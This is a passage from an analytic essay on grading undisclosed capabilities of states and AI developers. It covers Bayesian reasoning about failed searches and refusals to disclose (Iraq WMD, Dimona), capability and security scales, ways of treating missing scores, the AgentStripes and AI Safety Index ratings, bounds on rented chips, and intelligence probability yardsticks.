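A 1999 study for the IAEA comes close to the second case. It considered a network of 26 air-sampling stations in the Middle East, covering the places with enough roads, power and people to support a secret plant. A plant that separates plutonium releases krypton-85, which is very hard to trap. The stations could reliably detect a small plant of this kind across 85% of the area. A uranium centrifuge plant releases almost nothing, so the same stations could detect one across only 2% of the area.

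Suppose an analyst thinks the two kinds of plant are equally likely and treats those shares as detection rates. If the stations find nothing, her 20% estimate falls to about 12%, and the chance that any hidden plant uses centrifuges rises from 50% to 87%. Another year without detections at the same stations would barely change either figure.

Analysts of AI-assisted hacking have a similar problem. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* lists six sources of evidence, including criminal forums, publicly available hacking tools and the logs that AI companies keep of how customers use their models. Skilled attackers rarely post on the forums, and they probably have better tools than the public ones. If they run a downloaded model on their own machines, no AI company has a log of it. A careful attacker would be missing from all three sources, so finding nothing in them does not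 amount to three independent checks.

Investigators can also examine the damage after an attack, but victims don't disclose most attacks. The essay cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement. Its author expects advanced attacks to become harder to detect as attackers stop using the big providers and AI systems get better at hiding their traces. Reported attacks could then fall because the detection rate, d, has fallen, and an analyst still using last year's rate would wrongly conclude that attackers had lost interest.

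### When an actor refuses to disclose

Economists have an argument that an actor's silence reveals what it is hiding. Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, credits the argument to two 1981 papers in which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached it independently.

Suppose four developers have models that score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on some test, and each wants customers to think as highly of its model as possible. If nobody publishes, customers assume each model scores the average, 50. The developer with 80 gains by publishing, so it does. Customers now know that no silent developer has the best model, so they lower their guess to 40, the average of the remaining three. The developer with 60 then gains by publishing, the guess falls to 30, and the developer with 40 publishes too. The last developer gains nothing by publishing its 20, but customers can already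 infer the score from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes the same steps for companies in general.

The argument works only if disclosure is free, the audience can verify it, and everyone knows that the actor has the information. None of these conditions holds reliably for AI.

Disclosure helps competitors, which is why OpenAI kept its perplexity figures private for so long. If publishing hurts a developer as much as losing 25 points of reputation, only the developer with 80 still publishes. The developer with 60 would be left with the equivalent of 35, so it does better by staying silent and letting customers assume 40. The silent developers then range from the worst to the second best.

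Some claims about AI capabilities are much easier to verify than others. Outsiders could check the Riemann proof in a day without access to the model. Anthropic's announcement that Mythos had found hundreds of vulnerabilities in well-defended software was much harder to assess. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* recounts how observers argued about the company's motives, how serious the flaws were and whether smaller models could have found them too. If an audience discounts true claims along with false ones, a developer with good news gains less by announcing it.

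A developer may also publish no result because it never ran a dangerous-capability test, so a company that ran one and withheld a result it disliked can look the same as a company that never tested.

The argument also assumes that everyone agrees on what good news is, but a high score can help a developer with one audience and hurt it with another. A company that is selling shares wants investors to believe that it is ahead, but it may also want a regulator to think its model falls below some threshold and rivals to see no reason to hurry. Similarly, a state may exaggerate its capabilities to deter an enemy, or try to look weak if it is planning a surprise. If an investor and a regulator both assume the worst about a silent developer, the investor will conclude that its model is weak and the regulator that it is dangerous, so the same silence leads them to incompatible conclusions.

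An analyst can still learn from a refusal if she asks how likely the actor would be to refuse in each case. Let s₁ be the chance of silence if it has the capability and s₀ the chance if it does not:

probability after silence = p × s₁ / (p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀)

The formula for a failed search is the special case in which s₁ is 1 − d and s₀ is 1. With invented numbers and a starting probability of 20%, the result can go either way:

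| Situation | s₁ | s₀ | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State refuses an inspection it had agreed to | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| Developer that publishes little about anything | 90% | 80% | 22% |
| Developer that would boast to investors if it could | 40% | 80% | 11% |

Israel's reactor at Dimona is an example of the first row. American planes photographed the site during construction in the late 1950s. From 1961 to 1969, US scientists visited about once a year under an agreement with Israel, but Israel kept them out of most of the key areas. The National Research Council says these restrictions removed any remaining doubt about the programme's purpose. If the programme had been innocent, Israel could have shown that by giving the scientists more access, so its refusal was strong evidence that it wasn't. By the same reasoning, a developer that agrees to be tested and then turns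 down a specific test reveals more than one that merely publishes little. The developer could still have an honest reason, such as protecting a trade secret, and the analyst has to allow for that in s₀.

### Iraq in 2002

In a joint estimate in October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons and probably had up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. They also judged, with "moderate confidence", that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, search teams found that all three judgements were wrong.

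Senate investigators went through some 45,000 pages of documents without finding one "unambiguous" piece of intelligence that Iraq was still making banned weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. Analysts had attributed the lack of evidence to Iraq's skill at hiding things.

The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, from the presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, traces how they did this. In 2001 agencies learned that Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes, and the CIA judged that they were for centrifuges. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets as well, the CIA called this a probable "cover story". Satellite images from 2001 contradicted an informant, codenamed Curveball, who had described mobile biological weapons plants. Analysts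 explained that away as deception too, although Curveball had made the story up.

The CIA's nuclear analysts told the WMD Commission that only a very well-placed and reliable human source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. In the formula's terms, they had set d close to zero for every other kind of search, so no amount of such searching could have reassured them.

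Treating a failed search as confirmation is a worse mistake, because it breaks the rules of probability. An analyst's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she might hold after the search, weighted by how likely each outcome is. In the first example above, she has a 16% chance of finding the programme and going to 100%, and an 84% chance of finding nothing and going to 4.8%:

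0.16 × 100% + 0.84 × 4.8% ≈ 20%

If an analyst starts with an estimate of 20% and would raise it whether or not her search found anything, her estimate should have been higher before she looked. A refusal to disclose can justify raising an estimate, but then openness has to lower it.

In passages that Time quotes from *Misreading Intentions*, a January 2006 review of its own performance, the CIA concludes that "clumsy but genuine Iraqi moves toward transparency" had seemed to confirm that Iraq was hiding something. The National Security Archive (2012), a non-profit research library, obtained the paper after almost six years.

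According to the CIA's review, Iraq's leaders panicked when inspections proved more intrusive than they expected, secretly destroyed much of what they had not declared and got rid of the evidence. They could then no longer prove that the weapons were gone, so even a truthful declaration failed the economists' condition that claims be verifiable. Saddam Hussein also needed to convince the outside world that he had disarmed, to get relief from sanctions, but he wanted to look strong at home and abroad. He destroyed the stockpiles and kept obstructing inspectors. The weapons analysts never seriously considered that he might be doing both, though the WMD Commission doubts that considering it would have changed their conclusion.

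They could also learn from a new search, as IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002. The agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported in January and March 2003 that the tubes were not suitable for centrifuges, and said there was no evidence of a revived nuclear programme (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Suppose an analyst was 80% sure that the programme existed and gave the inspectors a 70% chance of finding it. Their failure to find it should have lowered her confidence to about 55%, which is still a serious suspicion but far from a settled fact.

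The agencies also misread an increase in evidence. Satellites took more than twice as many images of suspected Iraqi weapons sites in 2002 as before, because the agencies had decided to monitor the sites more closely. Analysts didn't know how much the coverage had grown, and they interpreted what they saw as new activity. Much of the apparent increase in activity may have come from the extra images.

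The official inquiries mostly blame the analysts' reasoning. The Senate committee's chairman, Pat Roberts, spoke of "collective group think" (PBS, 2004), and the WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. However, the National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* compares a draft of the CIA's public paper on Iraq with the published version and finds that every change strengthened the accusations. Both accounts could be true, since the analysts could have been honestly wrong while others strengthened their conclusions to make the public case for war.

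### Iraq before 1991

The analysts who assessed Iraq in 2002 were trying not to repeat an earlier mistake. In November 1990, US agencies had judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been pursuing several ways of enriching uranium at once and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected. They had treated a failed search as good evidence of absence, which is reasonable only if d, the chance of detecting a programme that exists, is high.

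According to the National Intelligence Council, which oversees such estimates, analysts in 2002 worried that they might face another surprise like the one in 1991. They had previously assumed too high a detection rate, and now they assumed one that was too low. The WMD Commission accepts that Iraq's record made suspicion reasonable, but objects that the suspicion hardened until no evidence could count against it.

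The earlier failure also shows that it is hard to estimate a detection rate from the historical record. The National Research Council reviewed past nuclear programmes and found that US intelligence had learned of "every known case" relatively early. It counts Iraq as a success because the agencies knew of its programme in the 1980s, even though they badly misjudged its size. An analyst could use this record, with some caution, to estimate how often such agencies notice that a programme exists, but Iraq would count as a failure if she were estimating how often they notice how far a programme has got. The true detection rate may also be lower than the list suggests, because a list of known cases can't include programmes that nobody discovered.

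### What to state before silence moves a rating

An analyst should let silence change a rating only after she has written down:

1. which capability she was looking for, and the smallest version of it that she could have found
2. the chance that she would have found it, as a range, and where that range comes from
3. which of her searches would have failed for the same reason
4. if the actor refused to answer, how likely it would have been to refuse with nothing to hide
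5. what result would have moved her estimate in the opposite direction.

She should do this before she sees the result if she can, because afterwards it is too easy to choose a detection rate that protects her existing conclusion. An analyst in 2002 who could not have filled in the fifth line would have had some warning that her theory could no longer be disproved.

For AI, the second line will often decide the rating. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a secret state programme at 20% and finds nothing in satellite images or customs records. If she believes these would have revealed a programme between 10% and 40% of the time, her new estimate is between 13% and 18%, which is the same grade as before on most scales. If she can't give even a rough range for d, the chance of detection, she should leave the rating alone and record that she looked.

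## Grading an actor when some of the evidence is missing

An analyst who looks for a capability and learns nothing still has to enter something on the form. What she enters can change the final grade more than the evidence she did find. The size of the change depends partly on the scale she uses.

### How to build a scale

An analyst begins by choosing dimensions, the separate things the grade should reflect. For a developer's hacking capability, these might be what level of security its models can defeat, how reliably they do it and how much human help they need.

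She then describes each level by observable acts. "Completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in at least five of ten attempts" is a much better description than "advanced offensive capability", which two analysts can read differently. Kimi K3 completed such an attack once in ten attempts, so it clearly falls short.

The analyst also has to decide what evidence is enough to assign a given level. She might accept the developer's own report of a success or require a result from an outside tester. If she doesn't set this standard, a developer that makes bold claims will get a better grade than an equally capable one that makes modest claims.

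#### RAND's classes of attacker

RAND, an American research organisation, sorts attackers who might steal an AI model's weights into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to a scenario about AI development, gives the definitions.

| Class | Typical attacker | Budget, up to | Time | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | hobbyists, untargeted attacks | $1,000 | several days | not specified |
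| OC2 | professional hackers working alone or in capable groups | $10,000 | several weeks | not specified |
| OC3 | leading criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | $1 million | several months | about 10 |
| OC4 | state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, standard operation | $10 million | a year | about 100 |
| OC5 | the most capable states, top-priority operation | $1 billion | several years | about 1,000 |

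These are mostly resources, which outsiders can sometimes estimate without seeing the attack. Like chip counts, they are an imperfect measure of capability, because a gifted team of ten may achieve more than a mediocre team of a hundred. The definitions also leave some cases open. An operation with $5 million and 12 people fits OC4 by budget but is close to OC3 by staff. An analyst who wants a lower bound should choose OC3.

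The classes describe operations, and one state can carry out several kinds. OC4 covers the routine work of leading intelligence agencies, which conduct more than 100 such operations a year worldwide. OC5 covers what the best of these agencies do against top-priority targets. Calling a state "OC5" therefore means that it can carry out OC5 operations, not that it intends to or does.

RAND pairs each class of attacker with a security level for the defender. Dean divides these into separate levels for model weights and algorithmic secrets. A company has level 3 security for its weights if it would have a 95% chance of stopping an OC3 operation that tried to steal them in under two months. This definition is precise, but outsiders can't test whether a company meets it. Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in December 2024, assuming that about 1,000 employees at such companies could work with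 the weights and that this left them exposed to insiders. If far fewer employees had access, the grade could be too low.

Splitting the scale was a good idea because a single security grade would hide the difference between a company that guards only its data centres well and one that guards everything well. Dean estimates that a thief has to move about 2 terabytes to steal a leading model's weights, but only about a kilobyte to steal an important research insight. Someone might get the insight by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000.

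#### The OECD's capability indicators

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, grades AI systems by what they can do. Its indicators, which it calls a beta version, cover nine domains, including language, problem solving, social interaction and creativity. Each has five levels. This is a shortened version of the language scale:

| Level | Knowledge and reasoning | How the system learns | Typical task |
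|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | matches keywords, no knowledge of the world | people write its rules | keyword search |
| 2 | knowledge from one body of text, basic problem solving | developers retrain it | analysing grammar |
| 3 | knowledge from several bodies of text, some logic and social reasoning | developers fine-tune it | scoring essays |
| 4 | web-scale knowledge, interprets context | continuously, without major redesign | dialogue |
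| 5 | real-time knowledge and critical thinking | throughout its life | describing videos |

The typical tasks help a rater because she can watch a system attempt them. But each level combines several requirements. A system might have the knowledge described at level 4 and still learn only when its developer fine-tunes it, as at level 3. The descriptions don't specify which level such a system should get.

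A single grade can hide differences between dimensions, as the OECD's own ratings show. The OECD found that language models could take problems phrased in everyday words, a level 3 ability, but the kinds of problem they could handle were closer to level 1. In social interaction, it gave level 2 to both ChatGPT 4o and Sony's AIBO, a robot dog. ChatGPT had a strong memory for social information but no body or sense of identity, while AIBO had a body and a basic identity but was worse at solving social problems. An official who saw only the grades would think the two systems were similar. Grading each dimension separately would make the rating longer but more useful.

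The same level can rest on very different evidence. For problem solving, the OECD identified five to ten AI benchmarks for each level, along with adaptable human tests. For creativity, it found no comprehensive benchmark and relied on examples of systems. The OECD also notes that a test may move to another level when researchers make it harder. Its "current" ratings date from the time of ChatGPT 4o, which is several generations old, so the descriptions are now more useful than the ratings.

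#### The National Cyber Power Index

An analyst rating a state's secret programme usually can't run its systems, so a scale like the OECD's is of little help. Harvard's Belfer Center used public evidence instead in its National Cyber Power Index, which ranked 30 states in 2020 and again in 2022. The index divided cyber power by purpose, such as foreign intelligence, domestic surveillance and attacks on an adversary's infrastructure. It scored each state's intent and capability for each purpose, multiplied the two scores and averaged the products.

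States keep their best tools for espionage and sabotage secret, which can lead analysts to misjudge their capability. Multiplying intent by capability carries any such error into the final score. In an invented example, a state has an intent of 0.8 and a true capability of 0.9, but public evidence supports a capability of only 0.3. It scores 0.24 instead of 0.72. A state with an intent of 0.3 and a capability of 0.8 also scores 0.24. A reader who has only the final scores can't tell which state was rated high on intent and which on capability.

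### Why averages assume equal steps

Averaging grades can mislead because it treats the levels as equally far apart. In RAND's classes, the budget limit rises by a factor of 10 from OC1 to OC2, then by factors of 100, 10 and 100 over the next three steps. Two OC3 operations have an average class of 3 and a combined budget of up to $2 million, while one OC1 and one OC5 operation have the same average but a combined budget of up to $1 billion.

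Averages can even put actors in the wrong order. Take two developers that an analyst has graded in three domains:

| | Grades | Average | Average if the top level counts as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Developer B | 1, 1, 5 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

Calling the top level 10 instead of 5 doesn't change the order of the levels, so both numbers are equally legitimate unless somebody has measured the distances between levels. But the change moves Developer B from second place to first.

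The median, the minimum and the maximum don't have this problem, because they depend only on order. Developer A has a median of 3 and Developer B a median of 1 however the analyst numbers the levels. But the median is a bad choice for an analyst worried about danger, who should report the maximum instead. If Developer B's 5 is for designing biological weapons, its two 1s don't reduce that danger.

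### Four rules for a blank

Suppose an analyst scores a developer on five items from 0 to 4. She knows three of the scores, which are 3, 4 and 2, and has nothing on the other two. The known scores add up to 9, and the most a developer can get is 20. (This example adds up grades, so it assumes equal steps too.)

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count blanks as zero | 9/20 | 45% | what nobody has seen doesn't exist |
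| Drop blanks | 9/12 | 75% | the blank items resemble the known ones |
| Bound | 9/20 to 17/20 | 45–85% | none beyond the ends of the scale |
| Impute | depends on the model | 45–85% | the model fits this developer |

The evidence is identical in all four rows, but an analyst who counts blanks as zero would call this developer mediocre, while one who ignores them would call it strong.

*Counting blanks as zero* rewards an actor for publishing anything, since even a 1 is better than a blank. This is useful for encouraging companies to be more open. In a capability rating, it can produce misleadingly low scores, because a state that wants to look weak can withhold information about its strongest capabilities.

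*Dropping blanks* rewards an actor that withholds its worst results. If the two missing scores were 0 and 1, this developer's full record would be 10/20, or 50%, but withholding them gives it 75%. Publishing only the 4 would give it 100%.

*Bounding* gives an actor much less to gain from hiding evidence, as long as readers look at both ends of the range. Looking only at the lower end is the same as counting blanks as zero, and looking only at the upper end lets a weak developer gain by hiding everything.

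Whether a range this wide is useful depends on the question. This developer is above 40% whatever the missing scores are. We can't tell whether it is above 80%, which would require both missing scores to be 4s. A 4 and a 3 would bring it to exactly 80%. Each missing score accounts for 20 percentage points of the range, so finding out either one would cut the width in half.

*Imputation* can give any result in the range. If the analyst fills both blanks with the developer's own average of 3, she gets 15/20, or 75%, the same as if she had dropped them, but it now looks as if she had five scores. If she instead uses the average of similar developers on those two items, which is 1, she gets 55%. Using peer averages rewards actors for resembling strong peers. A weak developer with the same budget and published scores as a strong one will be given the strong one's grades on the missing items.

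An imputed score can still be the best single guess. The analyst should mark it as imputed, give the range beside it and explain where the filled-in values came from.

### Why the items are blank

Statisticians ask whether missing values are *missing at random*. The term is misleading, since it doesn't require that blanks appear by pure chance. It means that, once the analyst has taken into account everything she can see, the hidden value has no further effect on whether an item is blank:

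P(blank | known facts, hidden value) = P(blank | known facts)

Small developers may publish fewer test results because they have fewer staff. If a small developer is as likely to publish a bad result as a good one, its unpublished results are missing at random, and the analyst can estimate them from the results other small developers publish. If it is more likely to publish good results, the unpublished ones are *missing not at random*, and estimates based on published results will be wrong even if she compares only developers of the same size.

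To see how large the error can be, assume that the true scores on an item are spread evenly from 0 to 4 and that developers publish the better ones more often:

| True score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share published | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

The published scores then average 2.8 and the unpublished ones 1.2. If the analyst fills both blanks in the earlier example with 2.8, the developer gets 73% instead of the 57% it would get with the correct 1.2.

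This reverses when an actor hides its strengths. If developers publish 90% of the 0s and 10% of the 4s, the published scores average 1.2 and the hidden ones 2.8. An analyst who imputes the hidden scores from the published ones gets 57% when she should get 73%. More published scores won't help, because developers select them in the same way.

She would need to see some of the results that actors withheld. An inspection, a leak or a court case that reveals a few of them could show whether withheld results tend to be better or worse than published ones. Without that, she can calculate the grade under both patterns and report 57–73%. This range is narrower than the full bounds of 45–85%, but unlike them, it depends on the publication rates she assumed.

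### A test of marking what is unknown

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) tries out a scale with an explicit mark for missing evidence. The scale grades AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools and works through a task in steps. An agent earns 0 to 7 stripes for how well its developers engineered it, for instance whether it stops after a set number of steps or asks a person before taking an important action. The scale rates safeguards and other engineering in published software, and doesn't measure how capable the underlying model is.

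The method has 40 items, called capabilities, each scored from 0 to 3. Naik and colleagues distinguish three situations that many scales combine. An item is *absent* if the evidence shows that the agent lacks it, *unassessed* if the evidence doesn't allow a score, and *not applicable* if it makes no sense for that agent. For example, an agent that never runs code doesn't need a secure place to run it.

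They also record how strong the evidence is. A claim in the documentation earns half credit, working code earns 70%, and an independent test earns full credit:

credit = score / 3 × evidence credit

A top score of 3 supported only by documentation gives 0.50, while a score of 2 that a rater can confirm in the code gives 0.47. Because such different situations can produce nearly the same number, the authors also report the scores and the evidence separately.

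Some items act as gates. If one of the basic items scores 0, the agent gets no stripes, however well it does elsewhere. If a gate item is unassessed, Naik and colleagues calculate the level once as if the agent had failed that item and once as if the item weren't there. When the two results differ, they report the level as undetermined and give both ends of the range.

They applied the method to 30 public repositories, which are online folders with an agent's code and documentation. Three language-model judges read excerpts from each. Nobody ran the agents, and under the method's rules no agent can earn more than two stripes without evidence from actual runs.

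| Result | Repositories |
|---|---|
| 1 stripe | 17 |
| 2 stripes | 1 |
| undetermined, 0 or 1 | 9 |
| undetermined, 1 or 2 | 3 |

Under an earlier version of the rules, which ignored unassessed gate items, all 30 had a definite level: 26 had one stripe and 4 had two. Ignoring those items again, with everything else unchanged, would change 11 of the 30 headline levels. The authors adopted the new rule after seeing the old rule's results, so the comparison can't show that the new rule is more accurate. It does show how much of the old rule's certainty came from ignoring what the judges hadn't seen.

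When the authors varied the weights and evidence credits at random 2,000 times, no more than one final level changed in any trial. When they lowered the safety gate's pass mark by one point, 13 levels changed. Scale designers should therefore probably worry more about where to set the thresholds than about the weights.

#### Did better agents leave fewer blanks?

Agents with fewer unassessed items tended to get higher scores. Naik and colleagues measured this with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For the headline score, ρ was 0.69. Part of that correlation comes from the scoring method, which counts blanks as zero for the agents with the least evidence. Naik and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with only the 15 items that the judges could score in at least 27 of the repositories, and ρ was still 0.50, with a 95% confidence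 interval of 0.16 to 0.76.

Developers who build better agents may also keep tidier code and documentation, which makes more items easy to assess. Alternatively, the judges may have happened to see more useful excerpts from some agents. The available data can't distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, the blanks contain information about quality, and dropping them would overrate agents with untidy code and documentation. If the second is right, the blanks mostly reflect how the assessment was done.

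The judges left 22 blanks on the gate items, and in every case the missing material was in the repository but not in the excerpts. The judges had seen a median of 11 files per agent, while the median agent had more than 130. A second panel given the same excerpts assigned the same level to 27 of the 30 agents. When both the panel and the excerpts changed, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same, which is no better than chance. This suggests that teams rating AI developers may disagree more when their sources differ than when their opinions do.

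These gaps are in the documentation and in what the judges read, and don't involve secrecy. Anyone can open a public repository and look for the missing file. So in the next version of their method, the authors plan to count an item as a failure if their tools can't find it anywhere in the release, and to leave it undetermined if the judges just didn't see it. That is fair when the whole release is public. But an outsider can't search everything a secretive developer has, so applying the rule there would mean counting blanks as zero again.

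### Companies that do not answer

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives letter grades to nine AI companies. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains until 3 June 2026, and seven experts graded the companies. The index rates safety practice and openness about it, so a failing grade is not evidence that a company's models are weak.

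The experts had public documents and the companies' answers to a survey about matters outsiders can't easily see, such as whistleblower protections. Five companies completed it. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Those four companies took the last four places. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. But as with the AgentStripes correlation, there is more than one possible explanation. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, and answering may also raise a company's grades by giving the experts more to credit. The Future of Life Institute's own account of the previous edition, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025), attributes the gap between the leaders and the rest partly to "limited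 disclosure" and partly to weak evidence of systematic safety processes.

Meta and xAI changed their behaviour between editions. In December 2025 Meta was the only American company that hadn't answered (Fortune, 2025), and it ranked sixth while xAI ranked fourth. By July 2026 Meta had answered and risen to fourth, while xAI hadn't answered and had fallen to seventh. These changes in rank fit the idea that answering helps, but the institute also credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework and criticises the gaps in xAI's testing, either of which could explain the change. Z.ai answered, but its D for information sharing was no better than the grades of Alibaba and xAI, which didn't answer.

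The Future of Life Institute's scorecard grades nine companies in six domains, and all 54 grades are letters. Eighteen are F, which counts as zero. There is no mark for "undetermined", so a reader can't tell a company that has no safeguards from one that hasn't disclosed them. For xAI, the institute reports "no evidence of a meaningful safety team", which could mean that xAI has no such team or that it hasn't disclosed one. The drop to an F is also especially large. By the usual American convention, a D− is 0.3 points below a D, but an F is 0.7 points below a D−.

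This harshness is defensible in a safety index. The public can't rely on a safeguard it can't check, and a company that scored well by staying silent would have little reason to answer next time. In a capability rating, the experts should enter "undetermined" instead.

Mistral also objected, telling AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing AI (NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). Users can download and modify Mistral's models, so it has less control over their use than a company that runs its models only on its own servers. In AgentStripes' terms, Mistral is claiming that some items are not applicable. That may be true of a few, but the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that his organisation had contacted the company "many, many times" without getting an answer to the survey. An analyst shouldn't let an actor decide which questions apply to it,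 or the actor will exempt itself from the awkward ones.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, avoids much of this difficulty because it measures only disclosure. It lists 100 things a developer could disclose about a model, such as where the training data came from, and gives a point for each one disclosed. If a developer publishes nothing about its training compute, zero is the correct score for that item, and graders don't have to assume anything about the missing figure. But the index can't show how much compute the developer used, and a secretive developer with an excellent model will get a low score.

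Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, notes that leading laboratories are disclosing less. If that continues while models improve, raters will have to fill in more missing information, and transparency scores will fall. Anyone who used those scores as a rough guide to capability would then wrongly conclude that capabilities were declining.

### Bounds on rented chips

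Analysts can put bounds on a quantity with missing data in the same way as a score with missing data. Chinese companies aren't allowed to buy Blackwell chips, but they legally rent them from cloud providers, companies that own data centres and sell computing time. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) tried to find out how much they rent. The providers don't publish the figure, and as far as King knows, they don't report it to the US government either.

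She got an upper bound by starting with all the leading AI chips sold and subtracting those that Chinese companies could not be renting.

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| All leading AI chips sold from 2022 to 2025 | about 20 million |
| Without sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services | about 16 million |
| Without the chips that leading American laboratories use | about 11 million |
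| Available for anyone to rent, after sorting the remaining buyers | about 9 million |

For the lower bound, she used the rentals that journalists and companies have reported, which total about 670,000 H100e. The Carnegie Endowment describes a deal of this kind, in which the Chinese technology group Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips. At roughly 2.5 H100e per chip, that is about 37,500 H100e, or about one-eighteenth of the lower bound.

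The upper bound of 9 million is more than 13 times the lower bound and less plausible, because Chinese companies would have to be renting every chip on the market to reach it. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000 if the reports are accurate, and ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million is close to that. The midpoint of a range is not necessarily a likely value, and here it is 4.8 million, seven times King's best guess.

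Neither bound is certain. The lower bound depends on press reports, and some of the contracts they describe may be for chips not yet installed. The upper bound depends on estimates of chip ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's own custom chips at almost 4 million H100e, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million, so this estimate alone could move the upper bound by several hundred thousand H100e in either direction. A careful analyst would therefore round the lower bound down and the upper bound up.

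The scale determines whether such a wide range allows a grade. ChinaTalk's figures imply that China had about 1.8 million H100e of its own, excluding rentals. Adding King's bounds gives a total of 2.5 to 10.8 million. If each level of the scale represents twice as much compute as the one below, the range spans about two levels and the grade is undetermined. If the question is only whether China has access to more than 2 million H100e, the answer is yes at both ends of the range, provided that the 1.8 million figure is about right.

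More evidence would tighten the upper bound the most. Each large rental that journalists uncover raises the lower bound by tens of thousands of H100e, but the upper bound could fall by a million or more if a big provider showed that it rented almost none of its chips to Chinese customers.

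## Stating likelihood and confidence

An analyst who has settled on a grade or a range still has to tell her reader how likely it is to be right and how well supported it is. She might think a claim is 70% likely after months of testing, or after hearing a single rumour. Intelligence agencies have rules for stating these separately, and some AI researchers have devised their own.

### The American and British scales

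The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, sets the rules for their analysts in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). An analyst who gives a probability in words must use one of seven bands, each with two permitted terms. The table compares these bands with the Probability Yardstick from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

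| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | about 25–35% |
| roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| likely, probable | 55–80% | likely or probable | about 55–75% |
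| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | about 80–90% |
| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

The American and British scales look almost the same, but a probability of 42% is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. A minister who read a report from each country could easily think the agencies disagreed. Neighbouring American bands share an endpoint, so an analyst whose estimate is exactly 20% can choose between two terms. The British bands have gaps between them, and no term covers exactly 50%.

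Britain's Defence Intelligence developed the first common yardstick for likelihood in the early 2000s, according to the UK government. Analysts express likelihood in words because most of their judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. The guidance also warns against sentences such as "if X happened, Y might happen", because "might" fits any probability above zero and nobody could show that such a sentence was wrong.

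ODNI has amended the American directive twice since 2015 without changing the bands. A 2022 amendment gave more independence to the ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure, and a later one requires annual training in the standards. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed the directive in April 2026, with a notice that all such policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction". The Defense Intelligence Agency still told analysts to follow the directive when it issued guidance in October 2026 on judging an army's will to fight, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance*.

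### Likely with low confidence, likely with high confidence

Under the directive, analytic confidence depends on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including how many sources there are and how good they are, and on how well the analyst understands the subject. She may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them. So a judgement about an unreleased model could read:

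"The model would likely complete a simulated attack on a company network at its next attempt. We have low confidence in this judgement."

Another analyst could write the same first sentence but follow it with "high confidence". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the less confident analyst knows of ten earlier attempts, of which seven succeeded, and that her colleague knows of 1,000, of which 700 succeeded. Going by the success rate alone, both put the probability at 70%, or "likely". The model then fails ten times in a row.

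| | Before | After ten failures | US term after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 7/10 = 70% | 7/20 = 35% | unlikely |
| High confidence | 700/1,000 = 70% | 700/1,010 = 69% | likely |

An official can see from the confidence level how much the judgement could change with new evidence. When confidence is low, she may want to pay for more tests before deciding anything, but she would gain little by waiting when it is high.

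Confidence also depends on whether the evidence fits the question. If all 1,000 attempts were on a network without defenders and the official wants to know about attacks on real companies, the second analyst should have low confidence too.

In this example, some of the uncertainty is chance, since the same model succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next. Most questions about undisclosed capabilities don't involve this kind of chance. For example, a state either has a stolen copy of a leading model or it doesn't, and good evidence would usually move the probability close to 0% or 100%. "Likely, with high confidence" should therefore be a rare answer to such questions. An official who sees it should ask what the good evidence is and why it left so much doubt.

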